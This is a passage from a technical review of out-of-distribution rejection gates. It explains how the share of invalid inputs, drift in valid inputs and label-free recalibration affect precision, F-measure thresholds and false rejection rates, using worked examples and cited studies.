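The house-number gate from Dola and colleagues has a false rejection rate of 2.4% and a detection rate of 93.8%. The table shows what to expect from 100,000 inputs at four values of π.

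| π | Invalid inputs refused | Valid inputs refused | Total refused | Rejection precision | Accepted-invalid share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46,905 | 1,200 | 48.1% | 97.5% | 6.0% |
| 27.8% | 26,079 | 1,733 | 27.8% | 93.8% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 938 | 2,376 | 3.3% | 28.3% | 0.064% |
| 0.1% | 94 | 2,398 | 2.5% | 3.8% | 0.006% |

The engineers tuned this gate on the mix in the 27.8% row, where 94 of every 100 refusals are correct. If one input in 1,000 is invalid, only 4 of every 100 refusals are correct, even though the gate still refuses the same share of valid inputs and the same share of invalid ones.

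This gate's detection rate D is about 39 times its false rejection rate R, so its precision is below one half when π, the share of inputs that are invalid, is below 2.5%. To reach 90% precision at π = 0.1% with the same detection rate, the gate would need a false rejection rate of about 0.01%. In practice, a threshold that rejects so few valid inputs would also detect fewer invalid ones.

The accepted-invalid share, by contrast, falls as invalid inputs become rarer. When π is small, the share is low mostly because few inputs are invalid to begin with. Even without a gate, it would be only 0.1% at π = 0.1%. Acceptance by this gate divides the odds that an input is invalid by about 16 at every π, so a low accepted-invalid share is little help in judging the gate unless π is reported with it.

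The gate rejects at least about 2.4% of all inputs, because it still rejects some valid inputs when no invalid ones arrive. When the share of invalid inputs, π, drops from 1% to 0.1%, the total rejection volume drops only from 3.3% to 2.5%. Staff who review the rejected images would have three-quarters of their former workload but find a tenth as many invalid images.

In medical diagnosis too, positive results become more reliable and negative results less reliable as the disease becomes more common. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) describes a system that recommends a needle biopsy, suggests no biopsy, or refers the image to a radiologist. As the assumed share of malignant nodules rose from 5% to 70%, the share of biopsy recommendations that were correct rose from 29% to 95%, but the share of "no biopsy" suggestions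 that were wrong rose from 0.05% to 2.07%.

A low π can also change which of two detectors is more useful. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images, including AIDE-ProGAN and an ensemble of several detectors. If 1% of images are AI-generated, AIDE-ProGAN has a precision of 57% and the ensemble 13%, because the ensemble's false-positive rate is 9.4 times as high. A test with equal numbers of real and generated images would make the difference look minor, since the same error rates would give precisions of about 99% and 94%.

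### Test sets with too many invalid inputs

Benchmarks often contain far more out-of-distribution (OOD) images than a gate would receive in use. Gutbrod and colleagues report that OOD images often greatly outnumber in-distribution ones in their medical benchmarks, which raises the measured precision of OOD detections. These precision figures don't apply to a clinic where nearly every image is valid. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) addresses this by reporting average precision separately for each share of OOD inputs.

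It is better to keep all the test images, estimate R and D as accurately as possible, and put the expected π into Bayes' rule. Brabec and colleagues advise against discarding invalid images to give the test set a realistic mix.

Discarding invalid images to match π = 1% would leave only 263 of the 10,000 in the house-number gate's test set. The 95% margin of error on the miss rate would rise from about 8% of its value to about 47%, and the estimated accepted-invalid share would be about as uncertain.

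Errors in R affect rejection precision most when π is low. Suppose a gate refuses 12 of 500 valid test images, or 2.4%. The 95% interval for R runs from about 1.2% to 4.2%. If the detection rate D is 93.8% and π is 1%, precision could be anywhere from under 20% to over 40%. Brabec and colleagues prove that, for any value of π, the error in precision is at most the larger of the relative errors in R and D. Doubling the number of valid test images may therefore improve the estimate more than doubling the number of invalid ones, even when the invalid ones are scarcer.

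### Why the best F-measure threshold moves

Since precision depends on π, so does the F-measure, which Dola and colleagues maximised to choose their threshold. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) gives it in terms of the two error rates:

F = 2πD / [π(1 + D) + (1 − π)R]

For the house-number gate, F is 0.94 at the tuning mix, 0.43 at π = 1% and 0.07 at π = 0.1%.

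A gate that refuses everything has D and R equal to 1, so its F-measure is 2π/(1 + π). *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves* (Flach and Kull) shows that this is the highest F-measure of any gate that refuses at random. It is 0.002 at π = 0.1%, 0.43 at π = 27.8% and 0.95 at π = 90%. A useless gate can therefore beat the house-number gate's published 0.94 if the test set contains enough invalid images.

Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Detection*, deliberately used this effect to inflate a detector's results. They trained a standard detector, a one-class support vector machine, on records from the KDD Cup dataset. They then moved the anomalies left over from the training data into the test set, reduced the number of normal test records, and picked the best threshold on the test set itself. The second and fourth columns below follow from their procedure and the formula for refusing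 everything.

| Test procedure | Anomalies in the test set | F-measure | F-measure of refusing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split, 20% of data for testing | 20% | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Training anomalies added to the test set | 55% | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Same, with 5% of data for testing | 83% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Same, with the best threshold for the test set | 83% | 0.97 | 0.91 |

The AUROC stayed at about 74% throughout, so the detector's ability to rank records had hardly changed. Fourure and colleagues recommend reporting AUROC instead of the F-measure. AUROC makes detectors easier to compare, but it doesn't test the threshold.

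The threshold with the highest F-measure also depends on π. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove a simple rule for it: refuse an input if its probability of being invalid is at least half the best achievable F-measure. The reason is easiest to see from another way of writing the measure:

F = 2 × (invalid inputs refused) / (all inputs refused + all invalid inputs)

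Suppose the gate rejects one more input, which is invalid with probability p. On average, this adds 2p to the numerator and 1 to the denominator. The fraction rises only if 2p is greater than its current value F, that is, if p is greater than F/2.

Density-based gates don't output such probabilities, but Lipton and colleagues also give the rule for any score s. If f₁ and f₀ are the densities of that score among invalid and valid inputs, the gate should refuse when

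π f₁(s) / [(1 − π) f₀(s)] ≥ F / (2 − F)

where F is again the best achievable value. When π falls, f₁/f₀ has to be larger to meet the condition, although the fall in F on the right partly offsets this.

In the earlier example, scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 for valid inputs and 3 for invalid inputs, and a standard deviation of 1 for both.

| π | Best threshold | False rejection rate | Detection rate | Best F-measure | Probability of being invalid at the threshold |
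|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.76 | 22.5% | 98.8% | 0.98 | 49% |
| 50% | 1.46 | 7.3% | 93.9% | 0.93 | 47% |
| 10% | 2.11 | 1.7% | 81.2% | 0.83 | 41% |
| 1% | 2.77 | 0.28% | 58.9% | 0.63 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 3.35 | 0.04% | 36.3% | 0.41 | 21% |

An engineer who tunes on a balanced test set would choose a threshold of 1.46, but one who tunes on realistic data with π = 0.1% would choose 3.35 and let through nearly two-thirds of invalid inputs. The thresholds differ because the F-measure trades off the two types of error differently as the proportion of invalid inputs changes.

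Lipton and colleagues show that if the scores carry no information, the best policy under the F-measure is to refuse every input, however rare invalid inputs are. Under this measure, whether the gate should refuse an image also depends on the other images in the batch. It should refuse an image with a 10% chance of being invalid if every other image is less likely to be invalid. If all the others have a 50% chance, the cutoff is about a third, and the gate should accept the same image.

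The rate of invalid inputs can also reverse the ranking of two gates, as Brabec and colleagues demonstrate with classifiers. When valid and invalid inputs are equally common, a second gate that detects 60% of invalid inputs and refuses 0.1% of valid ones would score 0.75, against 0.96 for the house-number gate. At π = 1%, the second gate would score 0.71 and the house-number gate 0.43.

Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, regards the moving threshold as a defect and proposes measures that leave π out. One of them, in the notation used here, is

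D / (αR + 1 − α)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily false rejections count. The threshold that maximises it stays the same as π changes. This makes the choice between the two errors explicit, but someone still has to choose α, and a fixed threshold isn't always what the situation calls for.

### Three definitions of the best gate

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, ask what the best rule would be if the distributions of valid and invalid inputs were both known. They give three answers, depending on what the system's owner wants.

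Their *cost-based model* assigns a cost to each outcome. Let c₁ be the cost of refusing a valid input, c₂ the cost of accepting an invalid one, and c₃ the cost of correctly refusing an invalid one, such as the time needed to retake an image. Let p(x) and q(x) be the densities of valid and invalid inputs, and r(x) the classifier's expected loss on a valid input x. Up to a common factor, the expected costs are:

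- accept: (1 − π) p(x) r(x) + π q(x) c₂
- refuse: (1 − π) p(x) c₁ + π q(x) c₃

The gate should refuse when accepting costs more. Dividing both lines by (1 − π) p(x) and rearranging gives the rule

refuse x if r(x) + (c₂ − c₃) × [π / (1 − π)] × q(x)/p(x) > c₁

A density-based gate has no access to r(x). If it ignores classification errors and sets r(x) to zero, the rule becomes

refuse x if q(x)/p(x) > [c₁ / (c₂ − c₃)] × (1 − π)/π

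This is the ratio test from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, with the constant now set by the costs and π. The factor (1 − π)/π is 9 at π = 10% and 999 at π = 0.1%, so when invalid inputs become 100 times rarer, the density ratio needed for refusal rises 111-fold.

Suppose accepting an invalid input is 100 times as harmful as refusing a valid one, and correct refusals do no harm. As the rate of invalid inputs falls from 10% to 0.1%, the likelihood ratio required to refuse an input rises from 0.09 to 9.99. The owner's tolerance for risk stays the same, with refusal justified once the probability that an input is invalid reaches 1/101, or about 1%. When invalid inputs are rarer, an input has to look more unusual to reach that probability.

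The *bounded TPR-FPR model* uses limits on error rates instead of costs. The owner sets a maximum false rejection rate and a maximum miss rate, and the best rule is the one that meets both limits with the lowest classifier error on accepted valid inputs. The rate of invalid inputs, π, isn't needed because the false rejection rate is calculated only from valid inputs and the miss rate only from invalid ones.

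A gate may be unable to meet its limits for valid and invalid inputs at the same time. In a synthetic example, Franc and colleagues require a gate to accept at least 70% of valid inputs and at most 20% of invalid ones. A rule based only on the classifier's expected loss can't meet both limits. A rule based on the density ratio meets them, but the classifier then errs on 15.7% of the valid inputs accepted. Combining the two scores reduces that error rate to 13.3%.

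In the *bounded precision-recall model*, the owner limits the false rejection rate and requires a minimum precision among accepted inputs, which is one minus the accepted-invalid share. This does require π. If a is the largest acceptable share of invalid inputs among those accepted, the miss rate has to satisfy

M ≤ (1 − R) × [(1 − π)/π] × [a/(1 − a)]

Suppose at most 1% of accepted inputs may be invalid (a = 1%) and the gate rejects 2.4% of valid inputs (R = 2.4%). The miss rate, the share of invalid inputs that the gate accepts, can then be at most 0.99% if half of all inputs are invalid (π = 50%), 8.9% if π is 10%, and 97.6% if π is 1%. In the last case, a gate that rejected 2.4% of inputs at random would meet the 1% limit, so the limit protects users well only when invalid inputs are common.

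By contrast, a minimum rejection precision limits R more tightly as π falls. For at least half of refusals to be correct, R can be no more than Dπ/(1 − π). With a detection rate D of 93.8%, that limit is 0.95% at π = 1% and 0.09% at π = 0.1%.

Despite their different aims, all three models lead to a threshold on the sum of r(x) and a multiple of the density ratio, but they set the multiple and the threshold differently. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) prove in a follow-up, *SCOD*, that no algorithm trained only on in-distribution data can reliably approach the best rule for every possible kind of OOD input. They also prefer limiting the error rates to limiting total acceptances, because π is usually unknown and often changes.

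Sometimes the total share of inputs refused matters, though, for example when a clinic has staff to review only 5% of its images. *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues, 2024) derives the best rule under such a budget, and the rule's constants depend on π. The house-number gate would stay within 5% as long as π is below 2.8%. At π = 10%, it would refuse 11.5% of inputs, and even a perfect gate would exceed the budget, because it would refuse the full 10% that are invalid.

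### Whether to retune when π changes

*Fusion Under Component Failure* advises practitioners to derive thresholds from their own base rate. Work in medical imaging gives similar advice. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) argues that researchers have paid little attention to changes in disease prevalence. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025) reports, from 30 medical classification tasks, that ignoring these changes can make decision thresholds and performance estimates much worse. It proposes estimating prevalence in the new setting from unlabelled data and adjusting the classifier to match.

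For a gate, whether this advice is right depends on what the threshold is supposed to achieve.

| Aim | Does the best threshold depend on π? | If π falls |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the false rejection rate | No | Keep the threshold |
| Limit the false rejection and miss rates | No | Keep the threshold |
| Minimise expected cost, with fixed costs | Yes | Raise it |
| Reach a minimum rejection precision | Yes | Raise it |
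| Maximise the F-measure | Yes | Raise it |
| Limit the accepted-invalid share | Yes | It can be higher |
| Limit total refusals | Yes | It can be lower |

When the harm from each type of error is fixed, retuning the threshold can make a large difference. In the example with normal scores, suppose that a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false rejection. At π = 10%, the threshold that minimizes expected harm is 0.70, which rejects 24% of valid inputs and catches 98.9% of invalid ones. If π then falls to 0.1%, keeping that threshold causes expected harm equivalent to 244 false rejections per 1,000 inputs. Raising the threshold to 2.27, the new optimum, reduces this to 35, although it then catches only 77% of invalid inputs.

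Nikolopoulos objects that costs are not always fixed. In fields such as financial supervision, he argues, the cost of missing an event grows roughly in proportion to 1/π as the event becomes rarer. In the cost-based rule, that growth would almost exactly cancel the effect of π, so the threshold would barely change. This seems unlikely to hold for most rejection gates. A chest X-ray that reaches an eye-disease program can do the same harm to its patient whether such mix-ups happen daily or once a year. Staff who rarely see mix-ups may be slower to notice one, which would increase the harm somewhat, but hardly in proportion to 1/π.

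Retuning the threshold for precision can reduce detection. In the same example, keeping half of all refusals correct means raising the threshold from about 1.2 at π = 10% to about 3.4 at π = 0.1%, which lowers the detection rate from 96% to 35%. A clinic whose staff are tired of false alarms might accept that, but it should know how many more invalid inputs it would miss.

The advice fails when the false-rejection budget is fixed. In this example, a threshold of 1.64 rejects 5% of valid inputs and catches 91% of invalid ones, whatever π is. A conformal threshold doesn't depend on π either. If π fell to 0.1%, retuning the threshold for the F-measure would reduce detection from 91% to 36%, even though the gate already met the budget. If π rose to 90%, the same retuning would exceed the budget by rejecting 22.5% of valid inputs.

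Keeping the threshold fixed also has a drawback, because at π = 0.1% the 5% budget produces about 55 false rejections for each invalid input caught. If that is unacceptable, the budget is too large for such rare invalid inputs, and the owner should openly set a smaller one instead of deriving it from the F-measure.

Some engineers set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores for all incoming inputs, without checking which are valid. This fixes the share of all inputs refused at 5%, but it doesn't control the share of valid inputs refused. If 10% of inputs are invalid and the gate separates them perfectly, it will refuse half of the invalid inputs and no valid ones. If the rate of invalid inputs, π, then falls below 5% and the engineers recalculate the percentile, the gate will refuse some valid inputs because it still refuses 5% of the total.

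### When the types of invalid input change too

So far, only the number of invalid inputs has changed, while their mix of types has stayed the same. In practice, a new booking system might prevent most misdirected X-rays but do nothing about blurred photographs. If wⱼ is the share of invalid inputs that belong to type j and Dⱼ is the detection rate for that type, the overall detection rate is

D = Σⱼ wⱼ Dⱼ

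A new mix of types therefore changes D but not R.

Experiments by Franc and colleagues suggest how much the miss rate can differ between types of invalid input. They tested six detection scores with handwritten digits as the familiar images and set each score to accept 80% of the digits. The highest miss rate among the six scores was 8% on images of letters, 10% on pictures of clothing and 29% on CIFAR-10 photographs.

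Suppose a gate rejects 20% of valid inputs and, among invalid inputs, misses 8% of letters and 29% of photographs. At first, the rate of invalid inputs, π, is 1%, and 90% of them are letters while the rest are photographs. The gate misses 10.1% of the invalid inputs, and 0.13% of the inputs it accepts are invalid. Then π falls to 0.5%, but 90% of the invalid inputs are now photographs. The miss rate rises to 26.9%, and the invalid share of accepted inputs rises to 0.17%. Applying Bayes' rule with the old miss rate would have given a fall to 0.06%.

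Engineers who have measured each type separately can recalculate D for a new mix, provided that no new type has appeared. If only π changes, the density ratio still ranks inputs in the same order, so only the best threshold changes. But a change in the mix of types also changes q, which can change the ranking, so moving the threshold may not be enough.

A ratio rule can fail badly when engineers are wrong about which invalid inputs to expect, as the one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues shows. With invalid inputs centred on 2, the ratio rule rejected only high values and outperformed the density gate. If the invalid inputs were centred on −2, the ratio rule would catch about 0.01% of them, while the density gate would still catch 52%. The density gate performs worse when engineers know which invalid inputs to expect, but its performance drops much less when they are wrong.

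A change of type can also be less visible than one from letters to photographs. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* warns that its prevalence calculations do not show how the system would perform on a different spectrum of cases. Of its 5,000 images, 3,574 showed malignant nodules. A clinic that sees fewer cancers may also see smaller or earlier ones, which could be harder to detect. Likewise, a hospital that cuts the number of invalid images may remove the obvious mistakes first, leaving those that its gate is worse at catching.

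## When valid inputs change after deployment

If only the number or type of invalid inputs changes, the false rejection rate stays at its calibrated level. It can change when the valid inputs change, for example when a clinic buys a new scanner or a car drives in snow for the first time. The threshold is then *stale*, because engineers computed it on data that no longer resemble the valid inputs. The conformal guarantee also no longer holds, because the new inputs and the calibration inputs are not exchangeable.

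### How a stale threshold fails

In the earlier example, scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean was 0 for valid inputs and 3 for invalid ones. The table shows what happens if these scores change but the threshold stays at 1.645.

| Change in the scores | False rejection rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 91% |
| Valid scores rise by 0.5 | 12.6% | 91% |
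| Valid scores rise by 1 | 25.9% | 91% |
| Valid scores spread out (standard deviation 1.3) | 10.3% | 91% |
| All scores fall by 1 | 0.4% | 64% |

In the third row, a shift of one standard deviation makes false rejections five times as common. In the fourth row, valid inputs have the same average score as before, so an engineer who monitored only the average would miss the change.

The change in the last row is the hardest to notice because staff see fewer false alarms, so the gate seems to improve even though its miss rate has risen from 9% to 36%. A loss of contrast could cause this in a gate that uses a likelihood score, since Nalisnick and colleagues found that moving pixels towards grey raised the likelihood of all their images.

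A rise in valid scores is also easy to mistake for a rise in π, the share of inputs that are invalid. If π is 1%, the gate rejects 5.9% of all inputs before valid scores rise by 1 and 26.6% afterward. An engineer who still believed that the false rejection rate was 5% would conclude that π had risen to 25%. The threshold should be raised, but an engineer following the cost-based rule would lower it in response to the apparent rise in π, which would reject even more valid inputs.

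### When only the mix of valid classes changes

The false rejection rate can change even if every kind of valid input looks the same as before. If vₖ is the share of valid inputs that belong to class k, and Rₖ is the false rejection rate for that class, the overall rate is

R = Σₖ vₖ Rₖ

Suppose 90% of valid inputs come from a class with a 3% false rejection rate and 10% from a class with a 23% rate. The overall rate is 5%. If the second class grows to half of the valid inputs, the overall rate rises to 13%.

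In *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021) measured how much these rates differ between classes. They tested seven image classifiers with several scores, including the classifier's largest output before softmax. They compared one shared threshold with a separate threshold for each predicted class, both set for a 5% false rejection rate. The table gives results for the largest-output score.

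| Valid images | Classes | False rejection by class, shared threshold | False rejection by class, class-wise | Average miss rate, shared | Average miss rate, class-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 | 2.5% to 8.8% | 5.0% to 5.1% | 39% | 42% |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 0% to 24.1% | 5.0% to 6.7% | 33% | 35% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 100 | 0% to 16.2% | 5.0% to 6.1% | 73% | 71% |
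| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | 0% to 27.1% | 5.1% to 10.0% | 57% | 65% |

Other scores were far more uneven. With a one-class support vector machine, the shared threshold rejected 99% of one class of traffic sign.

The class-wise results are probably too good. The false rejection rates across the ten CIFAR-10 classes have a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points, but with about 1,000 new test images per class, chance alone would produce about 0.7 points. Guarrera and colleagues therefore seem to have tested the thresholds on the same images they used to set them. The shared threshold's uneven false rejection rates are still a real finding, since chance can't explain gaps of 20 points.

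Class-wise thresholds also depend on the classifier. An input's true class isn't available at deployment, so the gate has to use the predicted one, and some images with a given prediction belong to other classes. If the mix of classes changes, the share of these misclassified images changes too, and the false rejection rate for that prediction can drift a little. A density-based gate usually runs before the classifier, but with class-wise thresholds it would have to wait for the classifier's output. Rare classes are also a problem, because each one needs enough calibration images of its own.

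Separate thresholds for each class don't help if the images within a class also change. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026), which concerns sets of possible labels rather than gates, argues that thresholds from old data need no new labels but work only if each class's new scores are suitably related to its old ones. Guaranteeing every class from a small sample of new labels can push a threshold to infinity, and a gate would then accept every input.

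### Thresholds set on training data

In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) measured how often thresholds meant to reject 10% of valid inputs rejected new ones. Thresholds set on training data rejected 19.4%, while those set on held-out test data rejected 10.0%. The study covered 96 combinations of an encoder, a set of valid inputs and a set of unfamiliar inputs. The inputs were photographs, texts and scanned documents, with no medical or driving data.

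The anomaly score was an input's distance to its nearest neighbours among stored training features. It measures something similar to a likelihood, since neighbours are far away where training data are sparse. The features of new valid inputs had a different spread from those of the training data, so correcting only for a shift in the average did not help. Correcting the spread as well removed about 75% of the excess when the new data's true statistics were known, but only 38% when they had to be estimated from the incoming stream.

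Balachandran calls this drift, but the training and test images of CIFAR-10 come from the same collection, with no real-world change between them. Some of the effect may instead come from using training data for calibration. Some of the encoders were trained on those images, and the feature scaling was also fitted to training data, which can make those data look more compact than new data. This would be the same mistake as fitting SelfOracle's curve to training errors. The 19.4% is therefore good evidence against calibrating on training data, but weaker evidence of how fast thresholds become outdated in use.

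### Recalibrating without labels

A stale threshold can be set again on recent inputs, but some of those inputs are invalid and nobody has marked which. Balachandran proposes a procedure called CDC that uses n recent scores, the old calibration scores and a target false rejection rate α, without trying to find the invalid inputs. Suppose n is 4,000, α is 10%, and η, the allowed chance of failure, is 5%.

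1. *Estimate an upper bound on π.* CDC calculates a conformal p-value for each recent score, using the old calibration scores. If all inputs were valid and unchanged, about half of the p-values would exceed 0.5. Invalid inputs tend to have p-values near zero, so a shortfall in the upper half suggests that some inputs are invalid. The estimate is 1 − 2 × (share of p-values above 0.5). If 1,800 of the 4,000 exceed 0.5, it is 10%. CDC then adds 2√(ln(2/η)/(2n)), or 4.3 percentage points, for sampling error. The upper bound, π_up, is 14.3%.
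2. *Correct the quantile.* To keep false rejections below 10% of valid inputs, the gate may refuse at most α(1 − π_up) of all inputs, or 8.6%.
3. *Add a sampling margin.* The 4,000 scores are only a sample, so CDC subtracts √(ln(2/η)/(2n)) + 1/n, or 2.2 points. The threshold is the score that 6.4% of recent inputs exceed.
4. *Repeat.* CDC recalculates the threshold as new inputs arrive, always using earlier batches to judge the next one.

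The total share of inputs refused, V, includes all false rejections, so V ≥ (1 − π)R, and therefore R ≤ V/(1 − π). With high probability, the margin keeps V at or below α(1 − π_up). If π_up is at least π, then R ≤ α. This proof needs no assumption about the scores of invalid inputs.

π_up must be high enough. Upward drift helps because it gives valid inputs smaller p-values, which makes π look larger than it is. The estimate can be too low if many invalid inputs have ordinary scores or if valid scores have fallen. An owner who distrusts the estimate can set π_up by policy, for example by planning for at most 10% invalid inputs.

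When invalid inputs are rare, an error in π_up has little effect on false rejections. If CDC ignored invalid inputs by setting π_up to zero, the bound on R would be α/(1 − π), which is 11.1% for a true π of 10% and 10.1% for a π of 1%. Sample size matters much more, because with 200 recent inputs the sampling margin alone exceeds 10 points and the gate has to accept everything. For a target of 1%, with the same estimate of π, CDC needs about 24,000 recent inputs before it can reject any.

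In 1,695 runs where the old threshold had rejected at least 12% of valid inputs and π was at most 10%, CDC reduced the mean false rejection rate to 4.2%, and no run exceeded 7.5%. Its median detection rate was about two thirds that of an oracle, a threshold set on current inputs known to be valid. The ratio was 81% when π was 1% and 54% when π was 10%. CDC detected less partly because it used less than half of the 10% allowance for false rejections on average, while the oracle used all of it.

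The proof also assumes independent inputs, but invalid inputs often arrive in bursts. CDC stayed within its limit in the 840 runs with bursts, with a mean of 4.1%. Balachandran derives a correction that would guarantee the limit even with bursts, but for 4,000 inputs in blocks of up to 100, it adds about 40 points to the margin, so the gate would reject nothing.

Recalibrating a threshold can restore the intended false rejection rate and still leave a gate that misses most invalid inputs. *When Normality Shifts* (2026) reports on a detector of fake speech with a target false rejection rate of 1%. On recordings from a different test collection, the old threshold rejected 20.2% of genuine speech. Resetting it from unlabelled recordings brought the rate back to 1%, but the detector then caught only about 1.5% of the fakes. A threshold set with labels did no better. After the shift, the detector's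 scores ranked genuine and fake speech less accurately. Changing the threshold doesn't change that ranking, so the detector needed a better score.

### Two worlds with the same stream

CDC's lost detection is partly unavoidable. Balachandran proves that without labels, drifted valid inputs can be impossible to tell from new invalid ones.

Two hypothetical cases start with 1,000 recent inputs, a target false rejection rate of 10%, and an old threshold that 10% of the original valid inputs exceed.

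- *World A.* All 1,000 inputs are valid, but they have drifted, and 145 now exceed the old threshold.
- *World B.* The valid inputs haven't changed. There are 950 of them, and 95 exceed the old threshold. The other 50 inputs are invalid, and their scores are distributed exactly like those of the 95. Again, 145 inputs exceed the old threshold.

The scores have the same distribution in both worlds, so any method that uses only the old calibration scores and the new unlabelled ones must set the same threshold in both. In World A, it may reject at most 100 inputs, so it must raise the threshold until only 100 of the 145 remain above it. In World B, that threshold catches 100/145, or 69%, of the invalid inputs. Someone who knew they were in World B could keep the old threshold, catch all 50 invalid inputs and still reject only 10% of valid ones.

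For the general proof, let P(t) be the share of original valid inputs with scores above t, and let t₀ be the old threshold, so that P(t₀) = α. The invalid inputs in World B have the same score distribution as the original valid inputs that score above t₀, so the share of them above any higher threshold t is Q(t) = P(t)/α.

In World A, valid inputs follow the mixture of both groups, so the false rejection rate is

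(1 − π)P(t) + πQ(t) = Q(t) [π + α(1 − π)]

Keeping this at or below α requires

Q(t) ≤ α / [π + α(1 − π)]

Q(t) is also the detection rate in World B, so the right-hand side is an upper bound on that rate. A threshold below t₀ does not avoid this bound, because it would reject more than α of the valid inputs in World A. For α = 10% and π = 5%, the bound is 0.10/(0.05 + 0.095), or 69%.

| π | Ceiling for α = 10% | Ceiling for α = 5% | Ceiling for α = 1% |
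|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 84% | 50% |
| 5% | 69% | 51% | 17% |
| 10% | 53% | 34% | 9% |

The ceiling applies to a worst case, in which invalid inputs score the same as the most unusual valid ones. A misdirected X-ray would probably score much higher than any photograph of an eye, and a method without labels could then exceed the ceiling. CDC kept about 67% of the oracle's detection, close to the 69% ceiling at π = 5%. As Balachandran more or less acknowledges, this is a coincidence, because most of the invalid inputs in those experiments were easier to detect than those the theorem assumes.

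The theorem does mean that every method without labels has to assume something about one of the two changes. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, assume that valid inputs stay the same. Scores in the stream are then a known mixture, and simple subtraction recovers the distribution of invalid scores:

F_invalid(t) = [F_stream(t) − (1 − π) F_valid(t)] / π

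Each F is the share of scores at or below the threshold t. To catch 95% of invalid inputs, engineers choose the highest t at which F_invalid is at most 5%. They need to know π or an upper limit on it, and setting that limit too high causes extra false rejections. With enough data, the method guarantees a detection rate without any labelled invalid inputs, which no conformal threshold does.

The subtraction method needs a lot of data when invalid inputs are rare, because dividing by π, the fraction of unlabelled inputs that are invalid, magnifies every sampling error. At π = 10%, the formula that Liu and colleagues prove requires about 315,000 clean inputs and as many unlabelled ones to keep the detection rate within 5 percentage points of the chosen value with 95% confidence. At π = 1%, it requires about 35 million of each. If the valid inputs have drifted, the subtraction treats the drift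 as invalid inputs and the guarantee no longer holds.

Information from outside the input stream can also distinguish drift in valid inputs from a rise in invalid ones. If scores jumped on the day a technician replaced a camera, drift is the more likely explanation.

### Detectors that learn from their own decisions

Some detectors update themselves to adapt to change. One type stores inputs that looked invalid and gives new inputs a higher anomaly score if they resemble the stored ones. Because it has no labels, it stores a fixed share of each batch, choosing the inputs with the highest scores.

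If a detector adds its highest-scoring inputs to its set of invalid examples, it will add many valid inputs when invalid ones are rare. For example, if it adds the top 10% of inputs and only 1% are invalid, at least nine out of ten additions will be valid, even if it ranks every input correctly. Other valid inputs that resemble these additions then get higher scores, and the detector adds those too.

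Balachandran models this with the share of the memory that is wrong, ρ. The share of new additions that are wrong is close to a straight line, a + bρ, where a is the error rate with a clean memory and b is the strength of the feedback. The memory stops changing when ρ = a + bρ, which gives

ρ = a / (1 − b)

The measured values of a and b give these results for a memory of invalid-looking inputs:

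| π | a | b | Predicted share of memory that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% |

At π = 1%, feedback causes almost none of the damage. There are too few invalid inputs to meet the fixed quota, so the quota fills the memory with valid ones even without feedback. At π = 10%, feedback causes most of the damage.

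When invalid inputs came in bursts and made up at most 10% of the stream, these detectors' AUROC averaged 16 points lower than that of the same score without a memory, and 11 points lower in a repeat with new random seeds. Detectors that instead stored familiar-looking inputs lost only about 3 points. A density-based gate that retrained its generative model on accepted inputs would resemble these detectors, though the study didn't test one.

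The proposed remedy, WARDEN, compares each candidate for the memory with a fixed reference set of valid inputs, not with the memory itself. An input enters only if its p-value is below about 0.6%, so a batch may add nothing. Errors can still enter, but they no longer make later errors more likely. In the main experiments, the share of wrong entries in the memory never exceeded 11.1%, compared with over 90% without this check.

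However, a clean memory added almost nothing to detection, and WARDEN caught a median of 11 percentage points fewer invalid inputs than the plain score did with the full false-rejection budget. For features like these, it seems better to leave out the memory. The fixed reference set can also become outdated. In the experiments, it came from held-out test data, so it matched the incoming valid inputs. A reference set collected before a drift would wrongly admit more valid inputs to the memory.

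### What labels can settle

Labeling a few inputs can distinguish World A from World B. Of the 145 inputs above the old threshold, 50 are invalid in World B and none are invalid in World A. If a person checks ten of the 145 at random in World B, the chance of finding no invalid input is about 1%.

Labels can also show when a threshold has started to fail. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, describe a test for systems that learn the right answer after each decision. It works like a series of bets that the error rate exceeds a limit ε. The bettor starts with one unit of money and after t decisions has

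Mₜ = ∏ᵢ [1 + λᵢ(zᵢ − ε)]

Here zᵢ is 1 if decision i was wrong and 0 if it was right, and λᵢ is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier decisions. If the error rate never exceeds ε, the bettor can't expect to gain, so the probability that the money ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The system raises an alarm if the money reaches that level.

With ε = 10% and a constant bet of 2, each error multiplies the money by 2.8 and each correct decision multiplies it by 0.8. If the error rate rises to 30%, the money grows tenfold in about 15 decisions on average, which is enough to raise an alarm at δ = 10%. If the error rate rises only to 15%, even the best constant bet needs about 190 decisions.

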